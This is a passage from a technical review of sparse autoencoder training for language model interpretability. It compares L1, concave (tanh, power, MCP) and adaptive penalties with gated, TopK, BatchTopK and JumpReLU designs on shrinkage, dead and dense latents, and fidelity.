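| Minimax concave | slope falling from 1 at zero to 0 at 3 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Logarithm | log(1 + a) | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Tanh | tanh(a) | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Square root | √a | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Fifth root | a^0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

### Concave penalties in statistics

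Statisticians developed several of these penalties to remove the bias of the Lasso. Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, studied penalties that become constant for large weights. Their SCAD penalty ("smoothly clipped absolute deviation") treats the smallest weights as the Lasso does, but its slope falls to zero as weights get larger. The penalty in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (Zhang, 2010) has a slope that starts falling as soon as a weight moves away from zero, so it can fall more gradually.

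The slope of the penalty should fall gradually because these penalties cannot be convex. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so a convex penalty steep enough at zero to switch off weak latents is at least as steep at every larger activation. The squared error can offset some concavity. For one latent, the total loss stays convex as long as the penalty's slope falls by less than 2 per unit of activation. For two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of ρ, the limit is 2(1 − ρ), or 0.2 at a cosine of 0.9. The slope of the minimax concave penalty in the table falls by 1/3 per unit, which keeps the loss convex for one latent but not for two with a cosine of 0.9. Beyond the limit, the loss can have several minima, and an optimiser may stop at one that is not the lowest.

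Removing the bias can also improve the choice of predictors. Zhang simulated regressions with 300 observations and 200 predictors, of which 40 mattered. At the same penalty level, the Lasso picked exactly the right 40 in none of 100 runs, SCAD in 27, and the minimax concave penalty in 81.

The same thing can happen in an SAE. Suppose 16 active latents have directions at right angles to each other, and an unneeded latent has a cosine of 0.1 with each of them. The L1 penalty leaves λ/2 unexplained along each of the 16 directions. These remainders add up to 1.6 times λ/2 along the unneeded latent's direction. This is above the threshold for activating, so the latent switches on and makes up for the shrinkage of the others. A penalty that is flat at the 16 activations leaves no remainder, so the latent stays off.

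Other methods keep the L1 form but vary its strength. Zou (2006), in *The adaptive lasso and its oracle properties*, gives each predictor its own penalty, which is small if a preliminary estimate of its weight is large. The second fit is convex, but it needs the preliminary one. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted L1 Minimization*, start with an ordinary L1 problem, then repeatedly set the penalty on each entry in proportion to 1/(|a| + ε) and solve again, where a is the entry's current value and ε is a small constant. Since 1/(|a| + ε) is the slope of log(|a| + ε) with respect to |a|, this amounts to minimising with a logarithmic penalty, which is concave, so the method may find only a local minimum. Candès and colleagues therefore advise against making ε very small, although a smaller ε brings the penalty closer to a count of the non-zero entries.

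In one of their examples, a signal had 130 non-zero entries out of 512, and the algorithm had to recover it from 256 measurements. Ordinary L1 missed 15 of the 130 and added 141 false ones. After one reweighting, the algorithm missed 6 and added 132, and after a second it recovered the signal perfectly.

An SAE encoder computes its activations in one pass, so it cannot solve a series of problems for each input. Training can instead use a concave penalty or weights calculated from earlier inputs. The 2012 review *Representation Learning* already lists one such concave penalty, log(1 + a²), for sparse autoencoders and traces it to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work on sparse coding. That penalty hardly shrinks strong activations, but its slope is zero at a = 0, so it shrinks weak activations without setting them to zero.

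### The tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic reported experiments with the penalty (A/B) tanh(Ba) on each activation a. The team had come to believe that shrinkage was partly responsible for its L1 autoencoders' low scores on loss recovered. At zero, the tanh penalty has slope A, the same as an L1 penalty with λ = A, so the two push equally hard on a barely active latent. The slope falls to 42% of A at an activation of 1/B and to 1% at 3/B.

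The tanh autoencoders had higher loss recovered at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to dense latents, which were more numerous than under L1 and, at the extreme, active on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B over a wide range did not solve the problem, and neither did several small changes to the architecture. (Sun and colleagues later found evidence that dense latents capture something real in the model, though this doesn't make them easier to interpret.)

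The team considered the explanation that the L1 penalty needs to push down on strong activations to keep latents sparse. A latent that is strongly active on many tokens incurs a large L1 penalty, whereas the tanh penalty never exceeds A/B per token. In the simplest version, only the total downward pressure matters, so a heavy enough tanh penalty should have eliminated the dense latents. It did not, so the team rejected this version and set the tanh penalty aside.

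Anthropic returned to it within a year. The training recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025 uses the penalty

λ Σᵢ tanh(c fᵢ‖dᵢ‖),

with c = 4 and a default λ of 20. It also replaces the ReLU with an activation function that jumps from zero to the full reading at a learned threshold. Training starts with about 10,000 latents active on each input, and λ rises linearly from zero until the end. A separate, very small penalty on inactive latents gives them a gradient, which the team found extremely helpful for reducing the number of dead latents. The team had not tested all of these choices separately, so it is unclear how much the tanh penalty itself contributes.

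With unit decoder directions, the slope of this penalty is 80 at zero. At an activation of 1, the slope is 80/cosh²(4), or about 0.11, so the penalty shrinks the latent by about 0.05. An L1 penalty with the same slope at zero would subtract 40.

However, that activation of 1 is only a local minimum, because keeping the latent on adds almost 20 in penalty, while switching it off adds only about 1.1 to the squared error. Activating an isolated latent lowers the total loss only if its feature is stronger than √20, or about 4.5, and at that strength the shrinkage is too small to measure. For any feature strong enough to be worth representing, the penalty is therefore almost exactly a fixed 20 per active latent. With the data rescaled to an average length of √n, this is about 0.5% of a typical squared length when n = 4,096.

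Gradient descent may not find the better of the two minima. For a feature of strength 3, the loss is 9 with the latent off and about 20 with it on. But if the activation starts above about 0.52, gradient descent moves it to about 3, where the penalty is nearly flat. Raising λ slowly does not help, because the latent settles near 3 while λ is small and stays there as λ grows. An L1 penalty avoids this problem because its slope is the same at every positive activation.

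This trap might explain why a heavier penalty failed to remove the dense latents in 2024. If a latent is strongly active on many tokens, the penalty's slope at those activations is negligible and stays negligible when multiplied by ten, while weak latents are pushed toward zero ten times as hard. L1 could therefore still keep latents sparse by penalising strong activations, even though the simplest version of that idea failed its test.

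### Powers below one

Another family of penalties raises each activation to a power p between 0 and 1:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ^p.

The Lp penalty is the L1 penalty at p = 1 and approaches a count of the active latents as p approaches zero. Lowering p limits how much of its strength an isolated feature can lose while its latent stays active. Comparing the loss at the best positive activation with the loss at zero shows that the loss is lower with the latent off once shrinkage would take more than a share p/(2 − p) of the feature's strength. This share is 100% for L1, 33% for the square root (p = 0.5) and 11% for p = 0.2, whatever the value of λ.

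The drawback is that the slope becomes infinite at zero, so a latent with zero activation is always at a local minimum, even if its feature is strong. In initial experiments for *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) found that training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Their method, p-annealing, therefore starts with the L1 penalty and lowers p gradually. They kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 of roughly 37,000 training steps, then reduced it linearly to 0.2.

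Lowering p also changes the size of the penalty, so λ has to be adjusted too. An activation of 4 contributes 4 to the sum at p = 1 but only 1.3 at p = 0.2. At each step, Karvonen and colleagues multiply λ by the sum of fᵢ^p under the old p divided by the sum under the new p, both calculated from recent batches. This keeps the total penalty the same when p changes. They found that with a constant λ, the penalty was far too weak early in training and the results were worse than with a fixed p throughout.

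The rescaling makes it possible to predict how much p-annealing should reduce shrinkage. For a converged ReLU autoencoder trained on squared error, the formula for the relative reconstruction bias γ generalises to

1/γ = 1 + E[Σᵢ fᵢφ′(fᵢ)]/(2R),

where R is the average squared length of the reconstruction, without the shared offset. For a power penalty, fᵢφ′(fᵢ) is p times the penalty itself. If the total penalty and R stay the same while p falls from 1 to 0.2, the excess of 1/γ over 1 falls to a fifth. An L1 autoencoder with γ = 0.83 would then move to about 0.96.

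On the chess and Othello models, p-annealing improved γ over a constant L1 penalty about as much as gated autoencoders did. This matches the direction of the prediction, which is only approximate here because the experiments penalised the length of the error instead of its square. P-annealing uses an ordinary ReLU encoder, whereas a gated autoencoder needs 50% more computation per pass.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the latents corresponded to known properties of the board, such as a knight on f3. For each property they scored the accuracy of the latent that detected it best, and they call the average of these scores coverage. Autoencoders trained with p-annealing consistently had higher coverage than those trained with a constant L1 penalty, and about the same coverage as gated ones, though in some comparisons the gated autoencoders had higher loss recovered. The test counts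 a latent as on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its own maximum, so multiplying all of its activations by a constant would not change the score. The improvement must therefore come from more than a uniform increase in activations, such as better directions or a better choice of active latents.

This agrees with the refitting experiments, in which a trained L1 autoencoder kept most of its disadvantage after its activations were raised. Training with a penalty that levels off for strong activations can also affect what the encoder and decoder learn.

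Annealing does not prevent dead latents. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of the latents were dead, compared with about 20% in their standard L1 autoencoders of the same size. The penalty's steep slope near zero may contribute to the difference, since it makes it harder for weak latents to recover.

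Brzozowski and Chung reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero by combining p-annealing with a constraint that sets eᵢ · dᵢ, the inner product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction, to 1. The combination also explained more variance at most levels of sparsity, but p-annealing alone had slightly higher loss recovered in the sparsest autoencoders. The constraint does not correct shrinkage by itself, because the encoder's offset can still subtract λ/2 even when a latent responds to its own direction with a slope of 1.

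### The adaptive elastic net autoencoder

Chaudhry and colleagues apply the idea behind the adaptive Lasso to SAEs. They give each latent i its own weight wᵢ in the L1 penalty and add an L2 penalty, which is the sum of squared activations. Statisticians call the combination of L1 and L2 penalties an elastic net. In the convention used here, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ + μ Σᵢ fᵢ².

(The paper halves the squared error, so λ and μ are twice its printed coefficients.)

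The adaptive Lasso needs a preliminary estimate of each weight. Here a running average mᵢ of the latent's activation takes its place. After each batch, training updates it to

βmᵢ + (1 − β) × (the latent's mean activation in the batch),

where inactive tokens count as zero. With β = 0.9999, the average reflects roughly the last 10,000 batches. Training then computes a reference value M, the mean of mᵢ over the 5% of latents with the highest running averages, and sets

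wᵢ = √(M/(mᵢ + 0.00001)),

clipped to between 0.01 and 10. These are the settings for the largest experiment, and the paper also tries the ratio without the square root. Dividing by M's scale in this way makes the weights independent of the scale of the data, and clipping stops the penalty on an inactive latent from growing without limit.

The weights could kill useful latents early in training. A latent that starts out inactive has a running average near zero, so its weight rises to 10, and the heavier penalty keeps it inactive. To prevent this, training holds all the weights at 1 for the first 4,000 steps, then gradually moves them to their adaptive values. This transition took 2,000 steps in the experiments on Pythia-70M.

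The L2 term addresses the instability that Chaudhry and colleagues blame for dead latents. It limits how far the best activations can move when the input changes, even if active decoder directions are nearly parallel. The L2 term and the adaptive weights both seem necessary. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, many autoencoders with adaptive weights but no L2 term collapsed, and those with an L2 term but uniform weights had more than 200 active latents per input.

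Chaudhry and colleagues compared their method with TopK autoencoders on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, and on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072:

| Model | L0, TopK | L0, adaptive | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 16.0 | 18.2 | 0.680 | 0.632 | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia-70M | 32.0 | 33.9 | 0.760 | 0.719 | 13.9% | 1.3% |
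| Pythia-70M | 128.0 | 127.5 | 0.904 | 0.854 | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 34.5 | 0.505 | 0.199 | 88.0% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.0 | 68.8 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 127.8 | 125.8 | 0.656 | 0.469 | 80.3% | 39.3% |

TopK explained more variance in every comparison, even where the adaptive autoencoder had slightly more active latents. The adaptive autoencoder had fewer dead latents in all but the first row. TopK was at a disadvantage on this measure because the comparison left out the auxiliary loss it normally uses to prevent dead latents.

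The adaptive autoencoder also spread its activity more evenly. On Pythia-70M at an L0 near 128, the most active 10% of latents accounted for 48% of activity, compared with 86% for TopK. The paper's discussion of the results attributes this to heavier penalties on frequently active latents, which make room for others. That cannot be right, because the paper's description of the method and its formula both give these latents smaller weights. The L2 term is a more likely cause. One latent with an activation of 2 adds 4μ to the loss, while two nearly parallel latents with activations of 1 add only 2μ, so the L2 penalty favours sharing a signal among similar latents.

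### Whether adaptive weights eliminate shrinkage

Chaudhry and colleagues present the adaptive weights as eliminating shrinkage, though they acknowledge in an appendix that some remains in practice. On Pythia-70M at an L0 near 128, their shrinkage score, a norm ratio, is 0.876 for the adaptive autoencoder and 0.954 for TopK. Imperfect reconstruction explains all of TopK's shortfall from 1 but only part of the adaptive autoencoder's. An unbiased autoencoder that explained 85.4% of the variance would score about 0.92, and the adaptive autoencoder's score is about 5% lower.

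The L2 term is one likely reason. For a single feature, the best activation under this loss is

a = (g − λwᵢ/2)/(1 + μ),

so the L2 term divides what is left after the L1 penalty by 1 + μ. With the coefficient that the paper uses for Llama, μ is 0.0002, which would make no practical difference. However, the reported squared errors are averages over the input's dimensions, and the L1 coefficients look too small to produce such sparse codes if the training loss summed the error. If training also averaged it, both penalties were effectively stronger by a factor equal to the number of dimensions. That would make μ about 0.10 for Pythia-70M, assuming the same coefficient, and 0.82 for Llama. The L2 term alone would then lower an isolated activation by 9% and 45% respectively. This might also explain why the adaptive autoencoder did so much worse on Llama, since the coefficient stayed fixed while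 the number of dimensions rose from 512 to 4,096.

The weights also reduce shrinkage less than the paper suggests. Its argument for negligible shrinkage is that active latents have weights near the lower limit of 0.01. But M is the average over the most active 5% of latents, so every latent outside that group has a weight of about 1 or more. A weight of 0.01 would require a running average 10,000 times M. On Pythia-70M the group contains about 205 latents, so no running average can exceed about 205 times M, and no weight can fall below about 0.07. Unless λ is lowered, adaptive weighting therefore makes the L1 penalty about as heavy as before or heavier for at least 95% of latents.

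Even with different limits, the weights would not reliably reflect the strength of an activation, because the running average depends on both how strongly and how often a latent activates. Suppose that λ = 1 and M = 0.1, and ignore the L2 term. A latent with an activation of 1 on 10% of tokens has a running average of 0.1 and a weight of 1, so it loses 0.5 each time it activates. A latent with an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 has a running average of 0.001 and a weight of 10, so it loses 5. Both would lose 0.5 under a plain L1 penalty, so the adaptive weights increase the stronger latent's shrinkage tenfold because it is rare.

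Ordinary regression avoids this problem because each predictor has a single weight, whose size can be estimated beforehand. A latent's activation varies from input to input. Giving each latent its own fixed penalty weight is still soft thresholding, only with a different threshold for each latent, so a latent's weak activations still lose a larger share of their value than its strong ones. A concave penalty such as tanh depends instead on the latent's activation on the current input, and not directly on how often the latent is active.

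Chaudhry and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, the activations approach those of an ideal code with no L1 penalty. The ideal code still includes the L2 penalty, so some shrinkage remains even in theory. The proof also assumes that the L1 penalty becomes negligible for every latent that is ever useful. In that limit, the penalty would no longer stop a useful latent from activating on inputs where its feature is absent. The L1 bias therefore disappears because the pressure that makes each input's code sparse disappears. A concave penalty can keep that pressure on weak activations and relax it only on strong ones.

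## Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

A concave penalty shrinks strong activations less than the L1 penalty does, but it still depends on their size. Three designs from 2024 select the active latents in other ways and do not penalise activation size. Gated autoencoders have a separate gate for each latent, TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

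### The gated encoder

A ReLU encoder uses a single number to determine whether a latent is active and how strongly. The gated encoder, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in April 2024, uses two. If rᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) is the latent's reading of the input, the encoder computes

pᵢ = rᵢ + cᵢ and zᵢ = mᵢrᵢ + hᵢ.

The latent is active if the gate value pᵢ is positive, and its activation is then max(0, zᵢ). The offsets cᵢ and hᵢ are independent, and the gain mᵢ is always positive. Both pᵢ and zᵢ depend on the same encoder weights, so a gated encoder needs only two more parameters per latent than a ReLU encoder. Separate weights for gates and magnitudes would make the autoencoder 50% larger.

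The difficulty is training the gate. A small change in pᵢ usually leaves the latent on or off as before, so the reconstruction error gives the gate's offset no gradient. A penalty on gate values alone would meet no resistance from that offset, and would lower it until the latent switched off. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train on a loss with three parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ) + ‖x − x̃‖².

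The first part is the usual reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty on the gate values. The third is an auxiliary loss, in which x̃ is another reconstruction that uses the positive gate values as if they were activations:

x̃ = b + Σᵢ max(0, pᵢ)dᵢ.

A latent that helps to reconstruct the input lowers the auxiliary loss when its gate value rises, and this counteracts the penalty.

For a single feature of strength g with the correct directions, the penalty and the auxiliary loss add up to λp + (g − p)². This is smallest at p = g − λ/2, so the gate value p shrinks just as an activation would under an L1 penalty. But the final reconstruction does not use gate values. The gain and the magnitude offset affect only the first part of the loss, which is smallest when z = g. The latent therefore switches on when g exceeds λ/2, with activation g. A fixed penalty of λ²/4 per active latent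 would give the same result.

The auxiliary loss uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it cannot change the decoder directions or b. Otherwise, the decoder would have to suit the shrunken gate values as well as the activations, and the L1 penalty could distort the dictionary again. The penalty can still affect the encoder weights, because the gates and magnitudes share them.

This design should remove the overall bias completely. Multiplying every mᵢ and hᵢ by the same factor scales all the activations without changing the support or the penalty. When training has converged, no such scaling can reduce the squared error, so the relative reconstruction bias γ is 1.

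### Results for gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and L1 autoencoders on the one-layer model GELU-1L, five layers of Pythia-2.8B and four layers of Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they trained the autoencoders on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention sublayers and the MLP sublayers, which contain the neurons. Each training step takes up to 50% more computation for a gated autoencoder because the decoder runs twice, so they gave the L1 autoencoders 50% more latents to make the comparison fair.

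Gated autoencoders had the better trade-off between L0 and loss recovered at every site in Pythia-2.8B and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. Some of the runs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B show this:

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Rise in the model's loss | γ |
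|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13.8 | 93.7% | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| L1 | 27.8 | 97.2% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| L1 | 46.4 | 98.0% | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Gated | 12.3 | 97.1% | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.5% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Gated | 67.3 | 99.3% | 0.12 | 1.01 |

The gated autoencoder was as faithful with about 12 active latents as an L1 autoencoder was with about 28. At an L0 of 28, it did half as much damage to the model's predictions as the L1 autoencoder.

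The comparison at layer 6 of Gemma-7B is less clean. Every listed L1 autoencoder for the residual stream there had lost more than 60% of its latents, and γ was as high as 1.6. An L1 penalty cannot raise γ above 1 in a converged autoencoder, so training had evidently gone wrong in some of these runs. The gated autoencoders' advantage at this layer may come more from stable training than from the absence of shrinkage. The layer 20 runs in the table are better evidence, since at least 88% of the L1 latents were still in use.

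Rajamanoharan and colleagues also changed the gated design one part at a time on GELU-1L. Letting the auxiliary loss update the decoder made the trade-off worse, which supports the reason for freezing it. Removing the gain mᵢ was slightly harmful, and so was giving gates and magnitudes separate encoder weights, even though this makes the encoder more flexible.

To test whether the gain in fidelity came with a loss of interpretability, the team had people rate 342 randomly chosen latents without knowing which design each came from. Raters answered no, maybe or yes to whether a latent had a clear explanation, and the team scored these answers as 0, 1 and 2. Each comparison matched latents by rater, model, layer and site. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06. This is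 weak evidence of an improvement but makes a large loss of interpretability unlikely.

### TopK autoencoders

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues removed the sparsity penalty. Their TopK encoder computes a reading for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The idea comes from a 2013 paper by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. The main training loss is the squared error alone, and L0 equals k, so there is no λ to adjust. Scaling all the encoder weights equally does not change which readings are largest, so γ is 1 at convergence for the same reason as in gated autoencoders.

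With 32,768 latents, TopK autoencoders reconstructed more accurately than ReLU autoencoders at the same L0 and about as accurately as gated ones. Their advantage over ReLU grew with the number of latents. When Gao and colleagues also put the reconstructions back into GPT-2 small, those from TopK damaged the model's predictions least, even compared with other designs that had the same squared error.

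TopK latents also seem to have fewer spurious activations. Gao and colleagues automatically described each latent by the short token patterns that activated it, then tested these descriptions on other text. At a similar L0, the share of activations that the descriptions predicted was over 1.5 times as large for TopK latents as for ReLU latents. The TopK descriptions were only slightly more likely to predict activations that did not occur. ReLU latents have many weak activations that often fit no simple pattern, and TopK sets most of these to zero.

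A latent outside the top k on an input gets no gradient from the main loss on that input, so a latent that never reaches the top k cannot recover. Gao and colleagues use an auxiliary loss to revive such latents. After the ordinary reconstruction, training takes the error e = x − x̂ and the dead latents with the largest readings. It uses these latents alone to form an estimate ê of the error, and adds

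α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss. Dead latents therefore learn directions that the live ones have missed. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda give the usual settings in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) as 512 dead latents and α = 1/32. Gao and colleagues also start training with each latent's encoder weights pointing along its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of latents were dead in their autoencoder with 16 million latents.

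A TopK autoencoder can adapt too closely to the k used in training. If users allow many more active latents afterwards, the squared error rises, because the autoencoder never learned to use the extra ones. The training loss can also include one eighth of the error from a reconstruction with 4k active latents. This prevents the problem but makes reconstruction at k slightly worse.

### Sharing the limit across a batch

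A fixed k also activates the same number of latents on every token. A token that marks the start of a text carries little information, yet a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 still activates 32 latents on it. A token with 40 features would lose at least eight of them. Gao and colleagues recognised this limitation and suggested that it would be better to constrain only the average number of active latents per token.

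Bussmann and colleagues introduced BatchTopK in December 2024. During training, it keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so each input keeps k on average. After training, the result for one input should not depend on the other inputs in its batch, so they use a fixed threshold for all latents. This threshold is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches.

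In tests on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B with k between 16 and 64, BatchTopK generally gave a lower squared error than TopK and did less damage to the models' predictions. The number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80. Complex inputs presumably fare worst under TopK, and BatchTopK lets them use latents that simple inputs do not need.

The shared threshold applies equally to all latents, so it is stricter for features that are always weak than for features that are usually strong. It can remove a weak feature completely, but it does not reduce the activations of the features that remain.

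### JumpReLU autoencoders

A JumpReLU encoder gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ. The activation equals the pre-activation value zᵢ if zᵢ is above θᵢ, and is zero otherwise. Unlike a ReLU's offset, the threshold does not reduce the values above it. In the earlier example of a noisy feature, a threshold of 1 keeps the latent off on 84% of inputs without the feature, while a genuine reading of 2 still gives an activation of 2.

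A gated encoder with shared weights is a JumpReLU encoder in another form. Its gate is open when rᵢ > −cᵢ. Multiplying both sides by mᵢ and adding hᵢ turns this condition into

zᵢ > hᵢ − mᵢcᵢ.

The right-hand side is the JumpReLU threshold θᵢ. If it is negative, the ReLU on the magnitude makes the effective threshold zero. For the gated latent that opened at a strength of λ/2, the gain is 1, the magnitude offset is 0 and the gate's offset is −λ/2, so θ = λ/2. BatchTopK also becomes a JumpReLU encoder after training, with the same threshold for every latent. These three designs therefore differ mainly in their training.

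*Jumping Ahead*, in which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU autoencoders in July 2024, trains them on the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active latent. If κ is that penalty, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + κ × (number of active latents).

For any one input, a tiny change in the threshold θᵢ almost never switches the latent on or off, so the loss on that input provides no useful gradient for θᵢ. But the average loss over all inputs changes smoothly, because a slight increase in θᵢ switches the latent off for a small share of them.

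Suppose again that one latent reads a single feature without error. Let q(θ) be the density of readings at the threshold, so that raising θ by a tiny amount δ switches the latent off on a share q(θ)δ of inputs. Each of these inputs saves κ in penalty and gains θ² in squared error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

(θ² − κ)q(θ).

The slope is zero at θ = √κ, where a latent should switch on under a fixed penalty. Training moves the threshold toward this value from either side. When many latents overlap, θ² is replaced by the average increase in error from switching off a latent whose reading is at its threshold.

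Training estimates the density from the readings that fall within a narrow window around θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which replaces the missing slope of a jump with an artificial one when computing the gradient. They choose the artificial slope so that the average gradient over a batch equals the estimate they want. A window of 0.001 worked well on data with a mean square of 1. If 4,096 readings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about four would fall in such a window, so the estimate from one batch is noisy. A wider window would include more readings, but some would be too far from θ to reflect the density there accurately.

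In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder directions learn from the squared error alone. This protects them from the L1 penalty more fully than the gated design does. Scaling the encoder and the thresholds together also leaves the support unchanged, so γ is again 1 at convergence.

### Comparisons between the newer designs

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, TopK and gated autoencoders with 131,072 latents on three layers of Gemma 2 9B, at the same three kinds of site as in the earlier paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 8 billion tokens and measured how much the model's loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently raised the loss less than gated autoencoders did, and it was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. It also took less compute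 to train than either, because it doesn't need the gated autoencoder's extra decoder pass or TopK's search for the largest activations.

Bussmann and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU and preserved the model's predictions better. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had lower squared error at every L0 they tested, but it preserved predictions better only at k = 16. These autoencoders were smaller than those in *Jumping Ahead* and were trained on an eighth as much data, so the results do not establish which design is better at full scale.

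Matching L0 is also difficult. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the interpretability comparison in *Jumping Ahead* used the available autoencoders closest to each target, whose sparsity sometimes differed considerably. They consider the lack of direct control over L0 a major drawback of JumpReLU. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already trained JumpReLU autoencoders with a different penalty, κ(L0/T − 1)², which penalises deviation from a chosen target T.

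Five people rated the interpretability of 405 latents from autoencoders with L0 near 20, 75 and 150, and the three designs received similar ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also had the language model Gemini Flash describe 1,000 latents from each of 154 autoencoders and predict their activations from the descriptions. The predictions were slightly more accurate for JumpReLU than for gated autoencoders, but accuracy varied far more between latents of the same design than between the designs' averages. Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, so the scores do not measure how well a description applies to new text.

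### Anthropic's replication

Anthropic ran preliminary experiments on the gated and TopK designs in June 2024, partly because its tanh penalty had improved fidelity but produced latents that were harder to interpret. Both designs had a much lower squared error than L1 autoencoders at the same L0, and they performed about equally well. The team had spent more effort optimising its L1 autoencoders, so better tuning of the new designs is unlikely to explain the difference.

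The designs differed in how often their latents were active:

| Autoencoder | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Anthropic concluded that gated and TopK autoencoders both have more dense latents than L1 autoencoders. The counts support this for TopK whether the threshold for a dense latent is 0.1% or 1%. The gated autoencoder had many more latents above 0.1% than the L1 autoencoder, but slightly fewer above 1%.

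The team then scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which design each came from. They rated how consistent each latent's examples were and how complex a concept the examples expressed, and found no discernible difference between the designs. They saw each latent's strongest examples and seven ranges of activation, but not the lowest ranges, because the weak activations of gated and TopK latents look different enough to reveal the design. The test therefore left out the ranges where the designs differ most visibly.

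An automatic test on 200 to 250 latents from each of four autoencoders gave a similar result. Gated and TopK latents scored as well as those of an L1 autoencoder that had a lower L0 and a far higher squared error. Anthropic cautioned that the test might be easier for the new designs, since their latents have fewer weak activations to predict.

Anthropic checked the densest latents separately because they contribute more than others to the reconstruction. In a TopK autoencoder with k = 20 and about 256,000 latents, they did not seem to be a problem. But with k = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens, and most of them had no clear meaning. Anthropic concluded that dense latents are a common result of reducing shrinkage and become a problem mainly when L0 is high. Since the new designs are accurate enough to work at a low L0, the team recommended using one. It also said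 that the dense latents produced by the tanh penalty might have been less harmful than it had thought, at least in large and very sparse autoencoders.

*Jumping Ahead* found a similar pattern a month later. TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders had more latents active on over 10% of tokens than gated ones did, though always fewer than 0.06% of the total. In an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, 0.06% is about 79. If each of those is active on at least 10% of tokens, an average of about eight or more are active per token, which is a substantial share of the active latents when L0 is below 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that penalising dense latents might remove JumpReLU's advantage over gated autoencoders, which may already be close to the best trade-off possible without dense latents.

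### Dead latents

Removing the L1 penalty does not prevent latents from dying. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Llama 3.1 8B with about 400 million tokens and no auxiliary loss, and 80 to 88% of the latents were dead at the end of training. Few latents died in the TopK autoencoders from *Jumping Ahead*, which had the same number of latents, an auxiliary loss and 20 times as much training data. The studies also used different language models, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the auxiliary loss.

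Some of the surviving TopK latents on Llama had practically identical decoder directions. Two such latents can split a signal in any proportion without changing the reconstruction, so their individual activations are poor measures of the signal's strength, even though the TopK design has no shrinkage.

Many latents can die in gated autoencoders too. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained gated autoencoders with 32,768 latents on two small language models, periodically resetting dead latents. At an L0 near 120, about 63% of latents were still dead at one site and 84% at another. Training used fewer than 60 million examples, which may have been too few for rare features.

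Wieciech and colleagues designed a signed autoencoder, in which one latent can have positive or negative activations and so represent both ends of a scale, such as high and low pressure. It keeps the gated autoencoder's auxiliary loss. When they removed that loss, 98% of the latents died and loss recovered fell to 27%, which supports the argument that gates need something to counteract their penalty. With half the width, the signed autoencoders reconstructed about as well and had far fewer dead latents. In a blinded review, the two signs of a latent seldom had opposite meanings that a person could name, so using fewer latents does not necessarily make them easier to understand.

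JumpReLU has an advantage here. In *Jumping Ahead*, few of its latents died even though training neither reset them nor used an auxiliary loss.

### A benefit of penalising magnitude

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) reports that the L1 penalty makes some latents more reproducible. Massive activations are extremely large values in a few dimensions, often on particular tokens. In the middle layers of the models studied, they made one direction account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance. TopK runs with different random seeds can build that direction from different sets of latents.

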